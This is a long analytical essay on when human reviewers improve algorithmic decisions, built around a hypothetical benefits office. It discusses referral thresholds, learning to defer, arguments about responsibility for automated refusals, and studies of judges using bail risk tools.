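An office that doesn't know its reviewers' error rate cannot tell which row applies to it. If that rate is 10%, having a person review a claim with a score of 0.5 costs more than paying the claim, even though review looks like a precaution.

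The cost of 0.3 also assumes that the officer has time for the reviews. Suppose 2,400 claims a month fall between 0.3 and 0.925. One officer working 160 hours a month would have four minutes for each. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, she can do only 480, and the office has to choose which ones. With a perfect reviewer, a referral saves 0.5 on a claim scored 0.8, but only 0.1 on a claim scored 0.4 or 0.9. Her time is therefore best spent on claims close to the refusal threshold, where the two automatic options are about equally bad.

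Chow's rule depends only on the model's uncertainty. It would treat two claims scored 0.6 identically, even if one depended on a hospital letter that officers read well and the other on business accounts that they usually misread. Researchers have tried to fix this with "learning to defer", in which the software can decide a case itself or pass it to an expert who may have information it lacks. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) traces this approach to a framework that Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018. Later versions fit the predictive model and the rule for passing cases together, so that training can focus on the cases the model will decide.

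To learn such a rule, the office would need past claims for which it knew both the officer's decision and the right answer. It could then refer the hospital claim to an officer and let the model decide the one with the accounts. It would also have to refit the rule when officers left or their training changed, because the rule depends on what the current officers are good at.

### When a person adds information

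An officer who is less accurate than the model on average may still know something about particular claims, so comparing average accuracy can't show whether a reviewer is worth having. The emergency-room study by Alur and colleagues tests this more directly by checking whether the person can tell apart cases that the model cannot.

Suppose 100 claims have identical records and a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are ineligible. No model that uses only the record can separate the 80 from the other 20. An officer reads the files and refuses 80 claims. If she refuses 64 of the ineligible claims and 16 of the eligible ones, she has refused 80% of each group, and her decisions carry no information about which claims are eligible. If she refuses 76 of the ineligible claims (95%) and 4 of the eligible ones (20%), she must be using something outside the record, such as a letter in the file.

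Identical records are rare, however. With only nine inputs, the 2,893 patients used to develop the analysis fell into 669 groups, most of them with just a handful of people. The researchers therefore relaxed the condition. They call a group S indistinguishable for a class of models if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the record, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, so the condition means that no model's prediction is more than negligibly related to the outcome within the group. The class of models was decision trees with at most three questions about the nine inputs and the score itself. This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' admission decisions were still related to the outcomes within these groups.

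The doctors were therefore picking up something that no tree of this kind could extract. The paper's abstract goes further and claims that no predictive algorithm could replicate their signal. The seven-group result doesn't establish this, because a more complex model might find the same pattern in the same nine inputs. The comparison of patients with identical inputs comes closer to establishing it, but the groups were so small that the researchers call the result only suggestive.

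Using the doctors' decisions in all seven groups reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. Using them selectively looked more promising. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One of these left decisions to the doctors only in the group where their judgment added most, and automated 86% of all decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need a bed, compared with 77.0% under the doctors alone, and admitted 97.4% of those who did need one. Under the guidelines, an algorithmic rule should admit at least 99% of patients who need a bed, so the researchers warn that this policy may be unsuitable for real use.

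A related paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), applies the test to chest X-rays of patients who may have a collapsed lung. The physicians did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. Human judgment also added substantial value in cases where several models agreed. A rule that sends people only the cases on which models disagree would miss these cases. When models share their errors, as Kohli's nine models did, such a rule can keep those errors from reaching reviewers.

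People and models can share errors too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who has her own estimate of some quantity and also receives an AI system's prediction. If she knows exactly how the two relate to the truth, she gains from any information in the prediction that is new to her. Usually she doesn't know how good the AI system is at the task. She can still be sure of gaining if the prediction has at least some minimum relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, with her own.

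With positively correlated errors, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her estimate that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the prediction and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in her estimate is noise, γ must be below 0.2. The more their errors overlap, the better the AI system has to be, or the worse she has to be, before relying on it is safe. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation and away from people and machines complementing each other.

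They then compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science data, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Their theory is about adding a machine to a person, whereas the benefits office adds a person to a machine, so the formula doesn't transfer directly, but shared errors do similar damage. Suppose the officer recognises every ineligible claim but wrongly refuses half of the eligible ones, perhaps because she sees the same incomplete record as the model. At a score of 0.8 she is wrong about 10% of claims, the same overall rate as the second reviewer in the earlier table. But all her mistakes are refusals of eligible people whom the software would also have refused at any higher score. The range of scores worth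 referring shrinks from 0.54–0.89 to 0.77–0.85. Showing her the original documents might help claimants more than giving her more claims to review.

### Who sets the threshold, and which claims nobody sees

Hill argues that a threshold can allocate attention and practical decision rights without any change to the organisation chart. If someone at the benefits office lowers the upper cut-off from 0.925 to 0.85, the software takes over refusals that the officer used to make, though her job title and formal authority stay the same. Hill wants researchers to find out who sets such thresholds and which cases the thresholds keep from human review.

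Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The 2018 paper by Agrawal and colleagues applies this distinction to a person who has formal authority over many kinds of decision but judges each one less well as she monitors more of them. Her best strategy is to monitor the kinds where her judgment is most valuable and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some decisions that she would have made better than the machine. If decisions that need judgment become more common, she monitors a narrower range, and the machine's real authority expands. These results come from a stylised model without data, but the officer with time for 480 reviews faces the same choice.

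However, she may not be the one who makes it. In emergency medicine, guideline writers who never meet the patients recommend the cut-off for a safe discharge. In the benefits office, a manager may decide how much weight to give each kind of error, or a developer may leave the software's default threshold in place. The legal position can also depend on how far a score determines the outcome. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as a decision.

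People can also put their knowledge into the system as a fixed limit. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The researchers show that such a cap usually adds nothing if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. A cap can help if the algorithm doesn't fully account for competitors, assumes the wrong kind of relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data. The benefits office could also set a limit by forbidding automatic refusals for anyone in hospital. That rule would protect the claimant with the missing payslip only if her record showed that she was in hospital.

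The office decides in advance how to handle claims outside the referral band. Suppose 1,000 claims a month score above 0.925, with an average of 0.96. The software refuses all of them, and about 40 come from people entitled to the money. Reviewing the whole group would cost 300 and prevent wrong refusals worth 160, so by the office's own figures it is right not to review them. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the same 40 refusals would count as 360, and even reviewing all 1,000 would be worthwhile.

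The officer cannot explain these refusals because she never received the files. Whoever chose the costs and the routes judged the whole class of claims, and accepted about 40 wrong refusals each month, before any of those claimants had applied.

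## Why an accountable person or institution is still needed

The benefits office can refuse 1,000 claims a month without an officer opening a file, knowing that about 40 of those claimants are entitled to the money. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five arguments for keeping people involved in decisions like these. Most of these arguments show that someone must answer for the refusals, which the head of the office could do without reading any. Further argument is needed to show that a person must examine each claim or take the last step before the letter goes out.

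The arguments also differ in whether they will hold up as software improves. Those based on what current software can't do will weaken, unlike those based on what people owe each other.

### Criteria that no score can choose

The first argument concerns the standard a system applies.

1. Every scoring system applies a criterion, such as a target, a threshold or a ratio between two kinds of error, and reasonable people disagree about which criterion is right.
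2. A score measures a case against the criterion but cannot show that the criterion is the right one.
3. People who impose a disputed criterion on others owe them a defence of it.
4. Therefore someone must answer for the criterion.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that scores borrowers. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging each borrower correctly, and so accept turning away some people who would have repaid. A more accurate model would not settle whether this is fair to those people.

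The argument usually supports only the conclusion that someone must answer for the decisions, not that a person must examine each one, because an organisation can choose a criterion once and apply it to thousands of cases. But *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), which applies Hannah Arendt's political philosophy to algorithms, points out that in social work the aim may be undecided, and the worker has to settle it with the client. A person does have to examine each case in work of that kind.

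The same article holds that algorithms can find new means but not new ends, partly because artificial intelligence works in one domain at a time. That reason is now weak, since a general-purpose language model could draft five eligibility standards for the benefits office and write an argument for each. But even with better software, the office would still have to adopt one of them, and the people who lost out could still disagree and ask why.

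Even a manager who faced no disagreement might not know which criterion to choose. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) discusses "normative uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. Building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, and the common advice to people who are unsure is to pick one. Cox objects that this advice ignores the stakes.

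Suppose the manager thinks it 60% likely that a wrong refusal is 4 times as bad as a wrong payment, and 40% likely that it is 19 times as bad. If she uses the likelier ratio, her threshold for refusing a claim is 0.8. If she weights each ratio by its likelihood, she gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 10, and the threshold rises to about 0.91. She would refuse a claim scored 0.85 under the first method and pay it under the second. A developer could build in either ratio, so the example is more an argument against careless objectives than against machines. But the manager's view may change as she learns how refusals affect people, and someone must be able to change the ratio.

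### When nobody judged the criterion

An organisation can name the person who answers for a decision even when nobody there has judged whether the criterion behind it is suitable. Walton (2026) argues this in *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In Walton's example, a firm adopts a hiring system that learns from the firm's past records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter reviews the ranking, can override it and signs off on the result, so the firm knows whom to hold to account. But the choice of what to predict had already settled what counts as merit, and nobody at the firm asked whether that definition suited the job.

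Walton separates this from the more familiar problem of nobody to hold to account. Many people could be held to account here, but none of them exercised judgment over what the system was looking for. Blame tends to fall on the junior employee who handled the decision last. Walton's remedy is "authorship", which means judging the system's goals, the standards for its output, how to check that output, whether to act on it, and the final form that someone will take responsibility for.

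A doctor who uses software to draft a clinical note can meet all five conditions. Her profession set the standards and she adopted them when she joined it, whereas the hiring firm bought its definition of merit. She corrects the draft to match what happened with the patient, and nothing enters the record until she signs.

This warning is useful for the benefits office, where the officer who signs refusals is the wrong person to ask about the 0.8 threshold. Walton is less clear about benefit claims that nobody reads. The paper says that all five judgments are necessary and that the last three are made anew for each decision, which would rule out automatic refusals. But it also says that a person who set the ends and standards can be answerable without being present when the action is taken, which would seem to allow automatic refusals. The hiring example supports only the more permissive reading,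 because the mistake there was the choice of target, which a firm can correct without a person examining every applicant.

Walton argues that a more reliable system makes the problem worse, because a good record makes it reasonable to stop checking. The argument therefore does not depend on machines being limited. Walton even allows in the preprint that a capable future system might do the judging itself. Someone or something would still have to answer for the criterion, though not necessarily a person.

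### Reasons that a claimant can dispute

Another argument starts from what an organisation owes the people it decides about.

1. An organisation that harms someone through a decision owes her reasons for it.
2. Those reasons protect her only if she can question them, and if someone has to put things right when they turn out to be bad.
3. She cannot question or sanction a model in this way.
4. Therefore a person or institution must answer to her.

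*Old Facts, New Beginnings* concedes that employers can also be secretive when people do the hiring. But a rejected applicant can at least challenge a person and demand an explanation. If an algorithm rejected her and the company doesn't understand why, she can only guess which inputs would have changed the result.

Some lawyers go further and want the stated justification to match the reasons that actually produced the decision. They conclude that people should keep making important decisions because modern models are too opaque to meet this standard. Cox replies that conscientious human judges often fail to meet it too. For example, a tribunal judge might think it 60% likely that a statute excludes a claimant, but rule in her favour because wrongly excluding her would do much more harm than wrongly including her. The written ruling may argue only that the statute includes her. Its legal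 reasons could be good, but they would leave out the weighing of likelihood against harm that decided the case.

If Cox is right, the demand for matching reasons does not justify preferring people to machines. Reasons are still useful because a claimant needs a ground she can dispute, though she seldom needs a history of how anyone reached the decision. If the reason in the letter is "no payslip for March", she can reply that she was in hospital then.

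The office can give her this kind of reason after she complains, as long as someone then examines her file. The argument therefore supports making someone answerable and examining files on request, but it doesn't require a person to read every claim beforehand. Examination on request is weak protection when people give up easily, as 240 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants did in the earlier example.

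The premise that a model cannot be questioned is already weakening, since a language model can write a clear justification and respond to follow-up questions. The premise that it cannot be sanctioned holds up better. Walton notes that being able to explain an output does not make a system the party that must answer for acting on it. If the justification is wrong, the office still has to pay the arrears and correct the rule.

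### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument is that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that we can fairly hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through operating instructions that specify what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

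A machine that learns during use doesn't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he loses money because he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and error.

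Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and a machine that chooses for itself can act in ways they never intended. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice of targets. The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that we found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

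The shared argument is this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning or autonomous machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so law and morality must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap these machines create. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

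Neither Matthias nor Sparrow treats a human check on every decision as a lasting solution. Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and observes that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would temporarily avoid the problem, but he expects the speed of combat to force people out of the decision. He adds that a pilot who gives final approval still depends on software that has already labelled each object on the screen as friend or foe. The responsibility gap argument therefore supports the conclusion that someone must answer for a decision, but gives little support to the idea that a person must take the final step in making it.

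The benefits office probably has no responsibility gap. It cannot predict which claims its model will get wrong, but it knows that about 300 of the 3,000 refusals will be mistakes. Matthias says that a known error rate does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. But Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is somewhat unpredictable, the commander who uses it accepts the risk, as she does with artillery shells that may land off target. A manager who sets a threshold knowing the error rate is in much the same position. She would be closer to Matthias's lift manufacturer if the model refitted itself every night on its own refusals.

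Sparrow argues that a gap in responsibility opens as machines gain autonomy and closes only if they become moral persons. More capable machines could therefore strengthen the case for keeping an accountable person or institution for a long time. If machines did become moral persons, an army would have to worry about them dying, which would defeat the purpose of sending them.

### Philosophers who deny the gap or welcome it

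Several philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, describe one strategy, which traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have had no control at the moment of the crash, but he chose to drink. Similarly, somebody chose to install the software. They also report Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view that in the relevant cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless, so there is no gap. According to Walton, Tigard thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology, while Königs thinks the supposed harms of the gap are exaggerated. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

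Munch and colleagues respond that if the people who chose a procedure were always fully responsible for its results, it would be puzzling that so many writers accept a responsibility gap. This reply is weak because many writers can be wrong. Munch and colleagues also borrow a more helpful definition from Johannes Himmelreich, in which a responsibility gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible does X, nobody else is fully responsible for X, and a normal person who had done X would have been responsible.

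The last condition separates gaps from accidents. If an employer files a claimant's wages under the wrong number, a careful officer with the same record would also have refused the claim, and nobody would blame her, so the mistake is an accident. If the file contained a hospital letter that any officer would have read, the condition is met, but the mistake can usually be traced to whoever decided that such claims would not go to an officer.

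A person can also take on responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Sparrow's worry about punishing commanders for things they did not control is weaker if the commander volunteered. The head of the benefits office would not even have to accept blame, because she can be accountable in Bovens's sense for a refusal that was nobody's fault.

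Munch and colleagues go further and argue that there is reason to welcome responsibility gaps. Their main example resembles the benefits office. A government must decide whether people or an AI system will handle applications for financial aid, and both would make the same kinds of errors at about the same rate. If people decide, each wrongful refusal harms an applicant and also makes someone else responsible for wrongdoing. This is bad for the responsible person too, who may face blame, punishment or guilt.

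They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad even without these consequences. Suppose your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, end up in hospital after a fight that one of them wrongfully started. You would hope that Anna didn't start it, even if nobody could ever find out who did. This counts in favour of automation, although other considerations can outweigh it.

One objection is that automation also takes away the chance to do right. Munch and colleagues reply by comparing a recruiter who classifies two applications correctly with one who classifies three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If right decisions are worth +10 and wrong ones −10, both recruiters score 20, yet it seems better to be the first. But much of this intuition probably comes from the racism, and an officer who misreads a bank statement has done nothing comparable. The government could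 also shield its staff from blame and still answer for their mistakes as an institution, so the argument is no reason to leave applicants with nobody to hold to account.

### Owning a grave decision

Susienka offers an argument that would apply even if an AI system always reached the same decision as a human expert.

1. People owe each other recognition respect, which is the respect due to every human being as a moral agent.
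2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person who understands what it means for her to make the decision, own it and tell her.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. Therefore people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases.

Susienka's examples include a life sentence and a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. She describes the decision-maker in such cases as "bearing the moral weight". Her concern is with judges and doctors who hand a machine the duties they already have to a particular person. This differs from the responsibility gap, which concerns harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. She leaves the question of which decisions are serious enough to public debate. A refusal that makes a family lose its home might qualify, while a small correction to a payment probably would not.

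Of the five arguments, this one most directly supports the conclusion that a person must examine each case, though only for grave decisions. It also requires a person to take the last step, but that isn't enough by itself, because a judge who reads out a sentence chosen by software is only reporting it. Susienka doubts that letting people override the software would fix this, because she expects them to do so rarely. Her argument does allow a judge to consult a score, as long as the judge then endorses the sentence for this defendant and understands what it will do to him. An officer with three minutes per refusal could hardly meet that standard.

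Other arguments from respect have weaker conclusions. Sparrow holds that even enemies in war are owed someone who accepts responsibility for killing them, or whom others can hold responsible. His argument supports only the conclusion that someone must answer for the killing. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to one of his later articles, calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

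A similar objection applies to Susienka's argument. Welfare offices turned people away by letter under fixed income limits long before they used predictive models, and few people thought this violated anyone's dignity. She could answer that it sometimes did, since she warns against turning grave moments into "merely bureaucratic affairs". But then her objection is to impersonal decisions, whether or not a computer makes them.

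Part of Susienka's argument is that present machines have no self-consciousness, no emotions and no share in human vulnerability. She sees no reason to expect that more autonomous systems will acquire the capacity for recognition. Even if one did, she would still ask whether people should pass these duties to something outside the relationships that create them. She also thinks that people who stop making hard decisions lose the habit of asking whether their laws are just. For example, a judge who has to sentence a particular man may come to doubt the punishment the law prescribes. This last reason could still hold however much machines improve, but it is a prediction about people, and she presents no measurements to support it.

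### The price in errors

Susienka assumes for the sake of argument that models and people are equally accurate, but they may not be. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. If doctors wrongly refused a life-saving treatment to 80 of every 1,000 patients and a model would wrongly refuse it to 50, insisting on a human decision for everyone would deny treatment to 30 more people per 1,000 who should have had it. Susienka's argument does not establish how many such errors are acceptable for the sake of respect.

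Cox says some legal scholars conclude from considerations like this that people have no right to a human decision, only to a better one. She calls this the Better Decision Argument and objects that it assumes we know what "better" means.

Susienka's objection is weak in the treatment example, where almost everyone would agree that 50 wrongful refusals are better than 80. It is much stronger in criminal sentencing, where no later fact can show that five years was the wrong sentence and four the right one. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a judge to be less accurate than a model. Accepting her argument risks more harm when errors are easy to count and sometimes fatal than when people dispute the standard itself.

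Giving patients the right to a human decision, rather than requiring one, would reduce errors. Patients who knew both error rates could choose the model, or accept the higher risk if they cared more about having a doctor decide.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The last argument concerns cases that a rule's makers did not have in mind.

1. The makers of a rule or model can provide only for considerations that they thought of or that past cases contained.
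2. Some cases turn on something else.
3. Following the rule in those cases gives a result that its own makers would reject.
4. Therefore someone must have the power to depart from it.

Susienka recounts how Google added hidden instructions to its image generator to show a diverse range of people, because earlier image generators had produced offensive stereotypes. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms got pictures of a racially diverse group. A Google executive explained that the company had failed to account for cases where showing a range was clearly wrong. Anyone who understood the purpose of the instructions would have known not to follow them here.

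Legal scholars draw a related distinction between rules and standards. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* explains Danielle Citron's definitions, in which a rule fixes the outcome for certain facts in advance, while a standard lets an official use discretion once the facts are known. Citron concludes that decisions that call for standards should not be automated. The article adds that discretion also allows officials to act out of prejudice or for private gain, and suggests that a diverse group of people, discussing the case as equals, may often judge better than one official. A benefits office with 10,000 claims a month could not convene such a group for each one.

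The office also has to find the unusual claims, which can have the same score as ordinary ones. It could have a person examine every claim, or let claimants ask someone to reopen a decision. Reopening is often enough if the office can undo the harm, for example by paying arrears within a few weeks. If a family will have lost its home by then, someone needs to examine the claim before the refusal takes effect. This is the strongest argument for having a person make the final decision, but her review helps only if she can consider information that the model did not use.

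This argument depends more on the limits of software than the other four do. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* observes that IBM's Watson could invent recipes but could not realise that your guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. A current language model told about the guests might well suggest the pizza. It might also flag a hospital letter that a tired officer would miss, so the office could reasonably let software propose exceptions. But if the office excuses one claimant's missing payslip because she was in hospital, others in the same position can expect the same treatment. Accepting the exception changes the rule for all of them, and someone has to answer for that change.

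## How people use model recommendations in practice

The officer at the benefits office makes the final decision on 3,000 refusals a month, but this protects claimants only if she can tell the wrong recommendations from the right ones. Studies in laboratories, hospitals and courts have tested whether people can do this. A full test measures how well people decide alone, how well the software decides alone, and how well people decide after seeing its output.

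Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input.

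### People with AI compared with either alone

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than the comparison.

| Person with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
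| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, in tasks where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever did better alone, in tasks where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did the task better with AI input, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation is free to do. If the law requires an officer to decide every refusal, the first row is the relevant one, and showing her a recommendation will probably help. The other rows matter more if the office could also let the software decide alone.

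The last two rows differ sharply, and one set of experiments in the collection suggests why. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people with the software 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and people with the software 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer over the software's. If this hypothesis is right, human review works worst on tasks people do badly, which are also the tasks where an organisation has the best reason to buy a model. The problem will also affect more tasks as models improve, because software will outperform people on more of them, as it did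 on the hotel reviews.

The combined effect also varied by type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions among fixed options, such as paying or refusing a claim, and +0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. The positive result rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the software's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

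The results behind these averages vary widely. Almost 98% of the spread reflected real differences between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and researchers chose tasks that suited an experiment. A benefits office can't use the table to predict its own result, but it should not assume that adding an officer to a good model will improve on the model alone.

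### Reviewers who never learn the answer

The results may have been poor partly because few participants had a chance to learn when the software was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the experiments in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis were run. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

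With feedback, the person and the software together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is weak. The pattern was stronger where the software also explained its output: g was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 with both, though the second figure rests on 24 comparisons and its range of plausible values includes zero. A reasonable interpretation is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is good, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell the difference.

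No experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something other than feedback may have caused the better results. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do this. They also warn that feedback helps people learn only if it is accurate and timely.

The officer learns that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals and wins, perhaps months later, so even years of experience might not teach her which recommendations to doubt.

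### A randomised trial in a bail court

Laboratory participants have little at stake, which makes a trial in a working court especially valuable. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge must either release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, scores the person's chances of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

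The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output, with a 50% chance in each case, and analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points.

Mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows what a person held on cash bail would have done if released. Randomisation partly solves this. Cases with and without the tool are alike on average, so the same share of people in each group would commit no new crime if released. The judge either releases these people, which the court can observe, or sets cash bail for them unnecessarily. Suppose the judge correctly releases 55% of all arrestees without the tool and 57% with it. Unnecessary cash bail is then 2 percentage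 points lower with the tool, even though its total remains unknown.

In the trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the use of unnecessary cash bail, or how often a release was followed by a new arrest. One reason is that they changed few decisions. The judge also did not reliably override the tool when it was wrong.

The trial did not clearly show that the tool would have done better than the judge by itself. No cases went to the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had, given what they observed. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the tool would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It was not clearly better or worse at catching people who went on to commit a crime. The judge alone was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was considered at least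 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios it was unclear which was preferable, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tested. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

The figures come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final results.

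In the Dane County trial, only one judge took part, and the score appeared only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who wants to treat everyone alike might pay little attention to a score that is missing half the time. In the simplest version of their model, a judge follows the tool if the share of cases with a score passes some threshold and otherwise ignores it. With a threshold of 60%, a trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, even though showing it in every case would change many decisions. Raji and Liu support this with theory and simulations, but they do not show that the Dane County judge behaved this way. The rise in agreement suggests that the judge paid the tool some attention.

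### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a much larger study, is less favorable to judges. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk report with scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended release far more often, these rates amounted to similar numbers of overrides, roughly 3,800 of recommendations to release and 3,300 of recommendations to detain.

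A judge may override a tool because she agrees with it about who is riskier but wants to release more people, or because she disagrees with its ranking. To isolate disagreements about ranking, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released, and compared that with how many of the people she released did.

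The estimate had to include people whom the judges had detained. The court assigned judges almost at random, so they received similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against the share that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

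At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seemed to lie in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.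 In the researchers' survey, the weaker judges ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important in setting bail than the better judges did, while the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. This makes it hard to let only the best 10% of judges override the model's recommendations.

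### Why the bail studies disagree

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, at least in avoiding unnecessary cash bail, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. Much of this conflict may come from differences in what the studies compared. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 25 would be arrested again if released.

| | Held | Held unnecessarily | Released and arrested again | Total mistakes |
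|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Tool holding as many as the judge | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The Dane County study compared the first two rows, so the tool's harsh cut-off counted against it. Angelova and colleagues compared the first and third rows, which removes the effect of the cut-off and leaves only the ranking. The same judge can do better than the tool in one comparison and worse in the other. A court where this happens might keep the tool's ranking and change its cut-off.

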